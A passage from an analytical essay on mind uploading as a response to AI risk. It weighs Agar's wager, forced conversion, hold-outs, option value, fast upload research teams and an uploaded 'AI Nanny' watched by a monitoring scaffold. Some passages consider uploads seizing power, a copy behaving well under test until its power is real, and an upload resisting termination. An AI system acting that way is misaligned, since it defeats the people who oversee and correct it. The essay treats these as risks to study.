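Agar thinks 80% would not be enough. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument for betting that God exists. If machines can think, someone who uploads gains a longer life and a better mind. If Searle is right that they can't, the person dies and a mindless machine takes their place. Someone who refuses stays alive either way, and can still have enhancements that leave the brain intact.

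Let p be the chance that uploading preserves the person. If death is worth 0 to them, an enhanced biological life is worth 1 and a successful upload's life is worth k, they should upload only if

p × k > 1.

With p = 0.8, k must be above 1.25, so the upload's life has to be more than a quarter better. Uploading would easily meet that condition if Kurzweil is right about the benefits. Agar argues that people would value those benefits much less than their size suggests. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million already buys most of what they want. Extreme enhancement could also make people stop caring about what matters to them now. Agar suspects that parents would be as horrified by the prospect of no longer caring about their children as by the prospect of being unable to protect them.

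In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy objected to an earlier version of Agar's argument, in which Agar had written that it needed only a chance above zero that Searle was right. The IEET, a technology think tank, explains in its account of the debate that this standard would rule out crossing the road, as well as the brain implants that Agar accepts. Levy also argued that Agar judged the benefits by present-day standards but the risks by the standards of healthy, long-lived people in the future. A millionaire cares less than a poor person about winning another million, while people who already had long lives and excellent memories might find the extra benefits of uploading much more attractive than people do today.

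Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters but maintained that it was large enough. He argued that when well-informed people disagree for reasons that seem honest, each side should take seriously the possibility that it is wrong. He said he was fairly sure that everything is physical but would not bet his life on it for a small prize. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) objects that this example merely restates the wager. The example does restate it, but it also fairly describes what a volunteer would be doing.

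Agar allows an exception for people who are dying, since they have little to lose. Supporters of conversion could say that AI has put everyone in that position. Suppose biological humanity has a chance q of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and a converted humanity has a chance s. If both kinds of life are equally good, conversion is the better bet when

p × s > q.

With p = 0.8 and s = 0.9, q must be below 0.72, so someone who is very pessimistic about AI could reject Agar's conclusion. But s would be well below 1, because uploads could still build an AI that destroyed them. The comparison also leaves out every other way of raising q, including a moratorium.

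### Betting everyone at once

Converting everyone by the same method would risk losing everyone at once, because either all the emulations could be conscious or none could. If we are 80% confident that they could be, there is a 20% chance that everybody would be lost. By comparison, if all 8.2 billion people had an operation with an independent 20% risk of death for each patient, about 1.6 billion would die. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the operation would almost certainly leave survivors who could learn from it and have children, while conversion might leave none.

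The 20% covers two different disasters. Someone might be 90% confident that uploads would be conscious and 89% confident that a conscious upload would be the original person, which gives about an 80% chance that both are true (0.90 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80). That leaves a 10% chance of a world without any experience, and about a 10% chance that 8.2 billion people would have died and been replaced by 8.2 billion conscious newcomers who sincerely remembered living their lives. The second world could still contain a great deal of happiness, but the people who converted would experience none of it.

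Converting people in stages seems an obvious precaution. Suppose we start out 80% confident that conversion preserves people, and that if it doesn't, the early cases have a chance d of revealing the failure, in which case the programme stops. Suppose also that the early cases never raise a false alarm. The chance of losing everyone is then 0.2 × (1 − d), and if the early cases reveal no failure, confidence that conversion preserves people rises to 0.8 / (1 − 0.2d).

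| Chance that early cases would reveal a failure | Chance of losing everyone | Confidence if they look fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 89% |
| 90% | 2% | 98% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The early cases would be good at revealing some failures, such as lost memories, insanity or an inability to learn. They would provide almost no evidence about whether an accurate emulation is conscious, since it would behave the same either way. They would be no more help with identity, because BioDave and DigiDave would both insist that they were Dave, and no brain scan could show which was right. On these questions, a programme that started with a thousand people and waited fifty years would be in the top row of the table, apart from any benefit of keeping some people biological as insurance.

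Better evidence might come from ordinary human brains. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* argues that the dispute between functionalism and integrated information theory will depend on which better explains human consciousness, however sophisticated machines become. If one theory correctly predicted when people lose consciousness under anaesthetic, or which brain injuries abolish it, that would be a reason to give more weight to its implications for uploads. Researchers could do this work before converting anyone, but it would not settle whether an upload would be the same person, which may not be a scientific question.

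### Guards with nobody to guard

Sotala and Yampolskiy remark that uploads could be useful guards even if nobody survived the process. This is true if only a small group uploads. An accurate but unconscious emulation of a careful safety researcher would do the same research, notice the same warning signs and refuse the same bribes. If twelve researchers uploaded and the process killed them, their emulations might still make the other eight billion people safer. Chalmers similarly points out that a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

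Such guards are valuable only because of the people they protect. If everyone converted and the uploads were conscious but were not the people who had converted, the guards would at least be protecting one another. If the uploads were unconscious, they might keep every dangerous AI in check indefinitely without benefiting anyone. Competition might eventually lead to the same result by replacing conscious minds with cheaper modules, but a mistake about consciousness could cause it as soon as everyone converted. Nobody would notice the mistake, since the uploads would still say they were glad to have converted.

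## What about people who refuse, and mistakes that cannot be undone?

Even if only one person in a hundred refused conversion, that would be 82 million people, roughly the population of Germany. The organisers would then have to force them or accept that not everyone would be converted.

### How many people would refuse

Nobody has surveyed the whole world about conversion, but surveys on much milder technologies suggest that far more than 1% would refuse. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 78% of Americans said they would not want a computer chip in their brain to help them process information, and 20% said they would. Vanian (2022), in *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, gives the sample as 10,260 adults and reports that six in ten would consider a chip they could turn on and off. This seems to misread the survey, in which 59% said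 an off switch would make widespread use of the chips more acceptable. Someone can think that without wanting a chip, and conversion by destructive brain scan could not be switched off anyway.

Americans also seem to oppose uploading itself. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in a mid-2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, 59% opposed uploading and 71% supported a worldwide ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. Young people in China were more divided. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) found that their reactions to living on digitally ranged from negative to positive, and that they disliked physical immortality most.

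People might feel differently if they were about to die. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people whether they would upload if their body was dying, and 38% said yes, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in a 2020 survey. But the later group first spent time on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, with clips from a television series and a video game. There was no comparison group that skipped the stories, so the increase may not reflect any change in public opinion. Even cryonicists, who hope that medicine will one day revive people frozen after death, disagree about uploading. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey in which only about half of them thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

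Better technology would win over some of these people, but probably not those who find the whole idea impure. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants, who read about a scientist who uploads himself by injecting tiny machines that replace his neurons. They judged his actions and did not say whether they would do the same. Those who cared most about moral purity, or who were most easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned him more, while science fiction fans were more approving. In one of the studies, with 160 visitors to a Finnish library, it made no detectable difference whether the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain.

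Many people may not want what conversion offers. Waite and Spencer (2022) report in *The promise of scientific immortality* that 60% of 5,153 British adults rejected the idea of living forever by scientific means, and 19% liked it. Younger people were keener, but Waite and Spencer point out that their enthusiasm may fade with age.

### Reasons to stay human

Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people who refuse would not simply be confused, which might make it harder to justify overruling them. He opposes radical enhancement, which means raising people's abilities far beyond anything humans can now achieve. He thinks the value of many experiences depends on what kind of being has them, a view he calls species-relativism. On this view, humans can be right to value a human way of life even if a posthuman would not.

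For example, someone might spend ten years learning the piano with a teacher who becomes a close friend. An upload that could install the same skill in a second would play just as well but have no reason to spend those years. No test of the upload's abilities would reveal the loss, and the upload might not regret it.

Transhumanists reply that people often outgrow things they once valued, and few adults wish they still enjoyed their childhood toys. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord also proposed a "reversal test", under which anyone who thinks that both more and less intelligence would be bad should explain why the present level is best. Agar reasonably answers that our relationships and projects developed around the abilities we have. But this doesn't show that new ones couldn't develop around greater abilities, as they do when a child becomes an adult.

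Neither side can prove the other wrong, so a person could sensibly choose either life. Agar's argument is weaker against uploads who stay much as they were, but uploads would probably have to change a lot to keep up with AI. His argument is strongest against converting everyone, because soon there might be nobody left who could enjoy the things he wants to protect.

### Converting people by force

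Forced conversion would not meet the 2001 definition of friendliness, which excludes involuntary alteration. Supporters could reply that the definition was not meant for emergencies. They could add that governments have conscripted soldiers and quarantined the sick, and that extinction would kill the people who refuse along with everyone else.

For this reply to succeed, supporters would need to show that leaving the hold-outs alone is dangerous and that nothing less drastic than forced conversion would remove the danger. Showing that AI might cause extinction, or even that conversion would help, is not enough, because willing people could convert without the hold-outs. Refusing conversion also differs from refusing a vaccine, because an unvaccinated person can infect others, while having a biological brain does not in itself endanger anyone. Hold-outs could build dangerous AI, but a government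 could prevent this by controlling the supply of AI chips, which it would have to do among the converted anyway. Forcing the hold-outs to convert could increase the danger, since each would then live on hardware that could run a great deal of AI.

It is possible to estimate how large the benefit of force would have to be. Suppose that a billion people refuse, and that we are 80% confident that conversion preserves people. Leaving aside the danger from AI, the expected number of survivors if the hold-outs are left alone is

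0.8 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.76 billion.

If a government forces them to convert, it is

0.8 × 8.2 = 6.56 billion.

Force would therefore have to raise the chance of avoiding extinction by about 3%, for instance from 90% to 92.7%, to save as many people as it kills. This calculation leaves out future generations and the wrong done to people who are changed against their will. If conversion turned out to kill people, the billion hold-outs would be the only humans left, and forcing them to convert would end the species.

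Fear can make such a gamble look better than it is. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may reject a plan with a 20% risk in favour of one with a 95% chance of carrying a 90% risk and a supposed 5% chance of carrying none. The second plan is far worse, because its total risk is 85.5%. Forced conversion could easily be this kind of mistake, because it would promise complete safety while relying on technology that nobody had tested on a whole population.

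It would also create a billion powerful people with a serious grievance. The government would be tempted to edit their minds to make them less angry. A commenter under *3. Uploading* similarly suggests that, in a desperate situation, researchers could edit, monitor and control an uploaded human until it was safer than an unfamiliar AI. The commenter admits that this would be "pretty dystopian" but would accept it to save humanity. A government that accepted this reasoning could probably use it to justify editing any of its citizens' thoughts.

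### Children and other people who cannot agree

A single programme to convert everyone could not be fully voluntary, even if every adult volunteered, because about 2.4 billion people are under 18. Parents can consent to surgery for a child who needs it, but a healthy child does not need conversion. Because conversion cannot be reversed, it is better to let children decide once they are adults, with a possible exception for those who are dying.

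Waiting would be hard on families if the parents converted first. A parent running at a hundred times human speed would experience 1,800 years while their baby grew up. Parents could run more slowly, but they might then lose their jobs to people without children.

Many adults with severe dementia or intellectual disabilities will never be able to decide whether to convert. A person with dementia might have left instructions while they were well, but a faithful scan would copy the damage to their brain, and repairing the copy would mean guessing what the missing parts had been like. For someone who has never been able to choose, a guardian would have to judge whether conversion was in their interest, even though philosophers disagree about whether anyone survives it.

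That disagreement makes informed consent difficult for everyone. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people died in similar operations, but nobody can count how many uploads are the same people who went in. Volunteers could still knowingly accept the uncertainty, as long as whoever sells the procedure doesn't hide it from them.

### When refusing costs too much

People can also agree because they have no real alternative. Six in ten Americans told Pew Research Center that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread. Some US states have already banned employers from requiring staff to have implants.

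Such laws would help, but employers would not need to require conversion if uploads did the same work for less. At first they could not, since running an upload might cost thousands of dollars per hour of human thinking. But if hardware became cheap enough, copying uploads could push wages below what a biological person needs for food and rent. *3. Uploading* describes a possible result in which the only biological people left are "breeders", who have children and then upload as soon as they can.

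A fair test of whether people are free to refuse conversion is whether they could do so and still have a home, enough to eat and medical care. Losing an advantage over other people does not make the choice unfree, just as someone who refuses to learn to drive will miss out on some jobs but has not been coerced. To pass the test, a society would have to guarantee people who refuse an income or enough property to live on, and keep doing so when they no longer contributed much to the economy.

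Poor people would need this guarantee most, and they may be the least keen to convert. Futurism describes a consumer report in which 41% of the wealthiest Americans, but only 19% of lower-income Americans, wanted to download their minds into a computer. A venture capital firm helped produce the report, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

People who refuse would face pressure from their families whatever their income. When Thornton and colleagues asked people to rank the attractions of uploading, being there for loved ones after death came first by a wide margin. This suggests that many people would convert mainly to stay with a spouse or child who had already converted.

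### What would protect the pedestrians

Yudkowsky liked to call people who stay biological "pedestrians", since pedestrians are slow and walk through rain and snow while others travel in air-conditioned cars. But he wrote that pedestrians have rights, and "You can't just run them over."

He thought it would be fair to leave the hold-outs the Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the solar system's mass. The Earth has about three millionths of the mass, so roughly 25,000 hold-outs out of 8.2 billion people would be enough. If everyone got an equal share of the mass, a billion hold-outs would be entitled to about 40,000 times the mass of the Earth, although nearly all of it would be in the Sun. The uploads would therefore give up very little by letting them keep one planet.

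But even if letting the pedestrians keep the Earth would require little sacrifice, others could still take it from them. It would be the most convenient place to build computers for a long time. Yudkowsky relied on the Sysop, his proposed friendly superintelligence, to protect the pedestrians. He expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth so that nobody could, for example, forcibly absorb the other people there or create an AI in order to torment it. If conversion is meant to keep people safe without such a superintelligence, pedestrians need some other protection.

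*3. Uploading* guesses that once some people are more than two or three times as intelligent as others, the most intelligent will exploit the rest unless a well-aligned AI enforces the law. Ordinary people do already live alongside others who are far richer and more powerful, but the powerful need workers and customers, and uploads might eventually need neither.

Pedestrians would still have some allies. Uploads who could not afford to run quickly would have reason to defend the rights of slow minds, and many would have biological friends and relatives, at least at first. The post's rule of one vote for each original person would also prevent uploads from outvoting pedestrians by copying themselves. If pedestrians' children also got votes, the pedestrians' share of the vote might even grow. But it would be dangerous to depend on the rule, because uploads would have a growing incentive to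 change it and more than enough power to do so.

### Keeping a way back

People who refused would also be valuable to those who converted, because a biological population preserves the ability to recover from a mistake. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that conversion kills people without anyone noticing. Most people convert now, but a reserve of R people stays biological for 20 years while researchers study consciousness and identity. If conversion does kill people, there is a 50% chance that the researchers find out in time. If they find nothing wrong, the reserve converts as well. At the present death rate, 1.1 billion people would die over 20 years if nobody converted, and the reserve would suffer its share of those deaths, D. Ignoring births and every other danger, the expected number of people alive at the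 end, in billions, is

0.8 × (8.2 − D) + 0.1 × (R − D).

| Share kept biological | Deaths while waiting | Chance that nobody survives | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 6.56 billion |
| 1% | 11 million | 10% | 6.56 billion |
| 10% | 110 million | 10% | 6.54 billion |
| 50% | 550 million | 10% | 6.48 billion |
| 100% | 1.1 billion | 10% | 6.39 billion |

Keeping 1% of people biological as a reserve halves the chance of losing everyone, but 11 million people die during the delay. A larger reserve does not reduce that chance further, and many more people die of old age and disease. This is a good reason to keep some people biological, but a much weaker reason to make everybody wait.

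The 50% chance of finding the mistake is probably too high. If it were 10%, a temporary reserve would reduce the chance of losing everyone only from 20% to 18%. People who never intended to convert would be better insurance, because they and their children would still be there even if the researchers found nothing. Relying on them also wouldn't force anyone who wanted to convert to wait. Some of those who refused would die of causes that conversion might have prevented, which transhumanists would see as a terrible waste, but they would have chosen that risk.

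A biological population could not repair every mistake. If the uploads turned out not to be conscious, it could continue the human species but not bring back the people who had died. If the uploads' values had drifted, biological people might be the first to notice but too weak to do anything about it, and they could be among the first victims.

### A divided world

The main danger of leaving hold-outs alone is that they and the people who become AI agents might fight. In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted a war that would kill billions, between "Cosmists", who want to build machines vastly more intelligent than humans, and "Terrans", who think this is too dangerous. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful to defeat. People turning themselves into such machines would frighten the Terrans for the same reason.

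There is little evidence that this war would happen. Many people tell pollsters they want to ban enhanced humans, but very few would kill to enforce a ban. The logic behind the prediction is still worrying, because the hold-outs' military position would get worse every year. Even if uploads sincerely promised to leave them in peace, nobody could be sure what much faster and heavily edited minds would want a decade later.

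Whether hold-outs attacked would depend largely on how much they trusted that promise. If they thought they had a 30% chance of surviving a war and a 60% chance of being left alone without one, they would do better to keep the peace. Slow conversion, shared government and mutual inspections might all increase their trust. Converting everyone would eventually remove the division between uploads and biological people, although uploads could still fight each other. But if a government set a deadline for everyone to convert, people determined to stay biological would know they would not be left alone, and they would have a strong reason to attack before the deadline.

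## Would converting a few people first, or everyone later, be safer?

Nobody would need to set such a deadline if only a few volunteers converted, or if everyone could wait until the danger from AI had passed. Several of the writers who take uploading most seriously as a safety measure want something like this. Their plans would need far less hardware than converting eight billion people and would leave most people's bodies alone. But they would give a few minds great power over everyone else.

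### A small team that thinks fast

The simplest plan is to upload a handful of AI safety researchers and run them quickly. At a hundred times human speed, each would do a century of thinking in a year. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagined this happening during an arms race. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the leader of an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first and could run its uploads a thousand times faster than people, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

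However, only an upload's thinking would speed up. Researchers also run experiments, and training an AI would take a computer just as long as before, so time spent waiting would limit the gain. At a hundred times human speed, a year's work would yield about 50 years of progress if waiting takes up 1% of a human researcher's time, nine years if it takes up 10%, and only two years if it takes up half. A month-long training run would feel like eight years to such an upload, which would leave plenty of time to watch the AI for signs of trouble. Salamon points out that uploads would speed up whenever computers did, so the programs they were studying would never seem to get faster.

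The first teams of uploads would probably be slow and very expensive. At the hourly cost estimated in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, twelve uploads running at five times human speed would cost about $4.2 billion a year and do as much thinking as 60 human researchers. The plan makes sense only once emulation is much faster and cheaper.

A small team would still shorten the wait. If the first upload appears in 2048, a moratorium on more advanced AI would have to last 22 years from 2026, instead of the 42 needed to convert everyone. If the moratorium has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting long enough rises from 28% to 51%.

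Salamon, too, expected a second transition, in which uploads would build other AI unless all such research stopped for good. She thought the world would eventually settle into totalitarianism, extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence. In her view, emulation probably improved the odds of a good outcome, but she was least certain that anyone could make it come first, because the same research would also speed up brain-inspired AI.

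A dozen people who could copy themselves might also seize power, by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. Outsiders could pause the team regularly to check its work, but the team would then lose most of its speed advantage. Suppose reviewers need one day to check every ten days of an upload's thought. At a hundred times human speed, those ten days take 2.4 hours, and then the team waits a day for the review. It therefore completes ten days of thought every 1.1 days, which is about nine times human speed. For the team to work at even fifty times human speed, the reviewers would have to check ten days of thought in 2.4 hours.

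Salamon suggested stricter controls, in which operators could test a person repeatedly from the same saved state and then confine the upload to a carefully defined role. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates are always open to view, and accepted that moral objections might rule it out. Saad argued in 2025 that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. This conflict could be sharp for an upload team, because pausing, resetting and constantly watching its members would make everyone else safer but would be a serious crime if done to any other colleague.

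### One person as the world's guard

Uploads could also be used to stop dangerous AI instead of working out how to make it safe. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" for this, but it would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees, so somebody would have to align it first. Alexey Turchin's working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny* replaces it with an uploaded person. Many copies of the upload would serve as the operating system of most of the world's computers, where they would watch for terrorists and anyone building a superintelligence, and intervene early.

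Turchin considers an upload safe partly because it would be hard to improve. Its program would be too large and messy for it to understand, and he expects the benefit of running faster to grow only with the logarithm of the speed-up, so running a thousand times faster would help only three times as much as running ten times faster. This makes the upload unlikely to grow out of control, but it also makes it a weak guard, because if one hidden project succeeded, the upload would face something much cleverer than itself.

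A "scaffold" of narrow AI, meaning programs with limited abilities, would surround the upload, recording its thoughts, calming strong emotions, rewarding useful behaviour, looking for signs of mental illness and blocking unauthorised copying. Turchin wants it because a human guard could fail in many ways. Most people do not want to be switched off when a task is finished. They become hungry for power, their moods change, and an upload without a body or friends might feel like a prisoner or a slave. He answers that bad behaviour is not normal for people, and that testing and the scaffold would correct it when it appeared.

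This makes the scaffold at least as important as the person inside it. Whoever chose the rewards and decided which emotions were too strong would control the guard, and through it most of the world's computers. Turchin also expects that an upload couldn't hide its thoughts, because people think in an inner monologue. But people do much of their thinking without words, and like Yudkowsky's Fred, they can be sincerely mistaken about why they want to do something.

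There would also be too few uploads to act as guards. If each upload needed 20,000 chips, 1% of the AI chips expected by the end of 2026 could run 20 of them. They could not watch billions of devices themselves, so they would depend on other AI to report what was happening, and that AI would have to be capable and honest.

Turchin would like a council of different minds, though he thinks many copies of one person might be enough. The council seems much safer, since the copies would all have the same blind spots. He does not expect either soon. He thinks the most likely version of the plan, which would convert nobody, is a group of ordinary people using narrow AI inside an organisation such as the US National Security Agency. He admits that secret services do not share humanity's values in general.

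### Choosing who goes first

Both plans depend heavily on who the first uploads are. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing them to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They would accept only informed volunteers between 21 and 65, and would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, dementia, a conviction for violence, or a diagnosis such as narcissistic personality disorder, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. They would also exclude the research team and its relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

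From the rest, they want someone happy, compassionate, good with people and averse to conflict. They value talent for finding new problems more than talent for solving known ones, because software can already do much of the solving. The candidate should care more about achievement, independence, new experiences and other people's welfare than about power and tradition. The organisers would advertise worldwide, give applicants a deliberately long and tedious set of tests, and then have the finalists live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed.

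Some of these criteria have little to do with trust. Feygin and colleagues favour achievement, independence and new experiences because people who value them tend to be happier, but a happy person who loves novelty might be quick to try editing their own mind. An aversion to conflict would suit a researcher better than a guard. The list of diagnoses would exclude many decent people but would not catch anyone who had never seen a psychiatrist. Feygin and colleagues also want the first upload to have AI research experience but exclude the project's own staff and their families, which leaves few candidates.

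Turchin warns of a "winner's curse", because someone who looks ideal may be a psychopath. Stricter tests can make this worse. Suppose one applicant in a thousand is a skilled manipulator who wants power, and each manipulator has a 50% chance of passing. If one in a hundred honest applicants passes, about 5% of those who pass are manipulators. If the organisers raise the standard until only one in a thousand honest applicants passes, but manipulators still have a 50% chance, the proportion rises to about a third.

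Feygin and colleagues prefer uploading several researchers at once, so the others could restrain one who went wrong. With the easier test, a team of twelve chosen at random from the finalists would have about a 44% chance of including at least one manipulator, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of having a majority of manipulators. A team is therefore much safer than a single upload if its members can outvote a bad colleague, but much more dangerous if one bad colleague can cause a disaster alone.

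Choosing an honest person would determine only the upload's initial character. Honest leaders in the experiments on power still got worse, and Feygin and colleagues accept that an emulation's experiences would shape it from the moment it began to run. Researchers could test an upload in a way they could never test an astronaut, by giving a copy what looked like real power and seeing what it did. But a clever copy might suspect a test and behave well until it was sure the power was real. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an upload that no longer saw the point of its work, and whether a contract signed by the original person would bind it. If the answer to both is no, a very powerful upload could stop working for the project and keep running.

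### Yudkowsky's change of order

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted to build friendly AI before uploading people, but he now wants to improve humans first. MIRI (2024), in an account of its own history, says that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that belief was completely wrong, and the institute turned to making AI safe around 2003. By the end of 2020, his colleague Nate Soares was writing that its latest research programme had "largely failed". In the 2024 account, both men think people should first enhance their intelligence, perhaps by uploading, and let the smarter people work out how to align AI.

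This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Yudkowsky had always said that nobody should launch an AI unless it was plainly more trustworthy than any person. He still holds to that condition but has lost confidence that anyone can meet it soon. His forecasts deserve some caution, though, since he once expected his own team to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*.

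He and Soares set out the danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and give their reasons for enhancing people on its website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?* They compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who felt they understood how to make gold and could not tell this feeling from real understanding. Chemists could recover from such mistakes, but the first mistake with a superintelligence might be the last. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might know when their ideas would work. They would also come "pre-aligned", with the same basic emotions and social motives as everyone else.

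The enhanced researchers would only need to be clever enough to build a safe superintelligence, not to become superintelligences themselves, so they could stop after a few changes instead of making thousands. This would avoid much of the danger from repeated self-modification. But extra intelligence may not make them less overconfident. Einstein, for example, spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

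Uploading is now only one of several possible methods. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's website, links mostly to work on biology, including choosing embryos, editing the genes of future children or of adult brains, and connecting brains to computers. None of these would turn anyone into an AI agent. Children born with edited genes would need about two decades to grow up, and a commenter under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* calls this a hope "on the scale of decades". The Truthdig article accuses Yudkowsky's side of eugenics in its title. That charge is more serious for embryos than for adult volunteers, because children can't consent to being born for a job.

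If Anyone Builds It argues that AI development must stop first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people might reasonably fear a power grab, but think this is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. That is plausible for modest enhancement, though they don't say who would design the institution or what would happen if its members became too intelligent for it to control.

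### A hundred paranoid uploads

Yudkowsky discussed uploading again on January 9, 2026, in an online discussion with Anders Sandberg and the transhumanists Max More and Natasha Vita-More. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Sandberg defended emulation as a slow and expensive route that would at least begin with human values. Yudkowsky was receptive and suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could modify one of themselves, observe what changed, and carefully repeat this until they were superintelligent or could solve the alignment problem. "A lot of humans start out friendly," he said, and he thought people could check whether they had made someone smarter in a way they cannot check an AI.

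Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes Yudkowsky as sceptical about people merging with AI to keep up with it. The two accounts are compatible, because making a small change to one upload while 99 others watch is very different from attaching a brain to an AI that nobody understands. Its author, who openly favours advanced AI, objects that people are black boxes too. This is true, but the uploads could compare the changed person with an unmodified copy, while there is no trustworthy original to compare with a new AI.

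Whether the uploads should take small steps depends on how the risk grows with the size of the step. Suppose ability is a single quantity and they want to double it, which takes eight steps of 10% or 70 steps of 1%. If every step has a 1% chance of doing unnoticed harm, whatever its size, the large steps carry a total risk of about 8% and the small ones about 50%. But if the risk falls with the square of the step, because small changes do less damage and are easier to judge, each small step has only a 0.01% chance of doing unnoticed harm, and all 70 together have about a 0.7% chance. Yudkowsky's caution would greatly reduce the risk in the second case but increase it in the first, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

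The watchers would also fall behind once the modified upload was much cleverer than they were, so they would have to upgrade some of themselves too. All of this would take time that only a halt to AI development could provide. Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China would ban advanced AI and use conventional weapons to bomb the data centres of any country that defied them. Sandberg thought treaties have more force than people assume, but that AI is becoming harder to monitor as it needs less hardware. More objected that stopping AI might take an authoritarian world government, and that people would die during the delay whom AI might have saved by curing ageing. Nobody knows how many lives AI would save.

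### The plans side by side

The table compares these plans with the 2001 plan of building friendly AI first and letting people convert later. Careful selection has no column because it is a way to improve the first two plans.

| | Fast upload team | Upload as guard | Stop AI, enhance people | Friendly AI first, conversion later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time? | Only with a moratorium of about 22 years | Only with a moratorium until the guard can take over | Only with a halt of years or decades | Conversion can wait, but the AI has to beat any unfriendly one |
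| Minds stay benevolent? | Depends on a few people under great temptation | Depends on one or a few people, perhaps for centuries | Likely if the changes are small | Depends on the AI |
| Society stays stable? | Yes, unless the team seizes power | Yes, but perhaps as a dictatorship | Probably, with a new elite | Yes, if the AI keeps order well |
| People survive as conscious beings? | Only the volunteers take the risk | Only the volunteers take the risk | Biological methods avoid the question | Only those who choose conversion take the risk |
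| Those who refuse are not wronged? | Yes, if the team stays honest | They can refuse conversion but not surveillance | Adults can refuse, but embryos cannot | Yes, if the AI is friendly |
| Main danger removed | Losing everyone to a failed conversion | Other people's dangerous AI | Relying on AI that nobody understands | Having to convert before anyone knows whether it is safe |
| Main danger added | A takeover by a few very fast minds | Permanent rule by one person or whoever controls the scaffold | A long halt that may collapse | A single mistake in the AI's goals |

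Building a friendly AI first has the fewest problems in the table, but only because this plan assumes success at the hardest task. If the AI is friendly, people can study consciousness for as long as they like, and anyone who prefers to stay biological can. The other plans are mostly ways to reach that point. For example, people could stop AI development, enhance a few researchers, have them build a friendly AI and then let everyone choose whether to convert. Yudkowsky's present view is close to this, although he is open to the uploads becoming the superintelligence themselves.

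A sequence like this fails if any part of it fails. Suppose the moratorium has the 51% chance worked out above, the enhanced researchers have an 80% chance of staying trustworthy, and they then have a 50% chance of building a friendly AI. The last two figures are guesses. The chance that everything works is

0.51 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20.

Perfectly trustworthy researchers would raise this only to 26%. A moratorium certain to hold would raise it to 40%, even if nobody learned more about choosing whom to upload.
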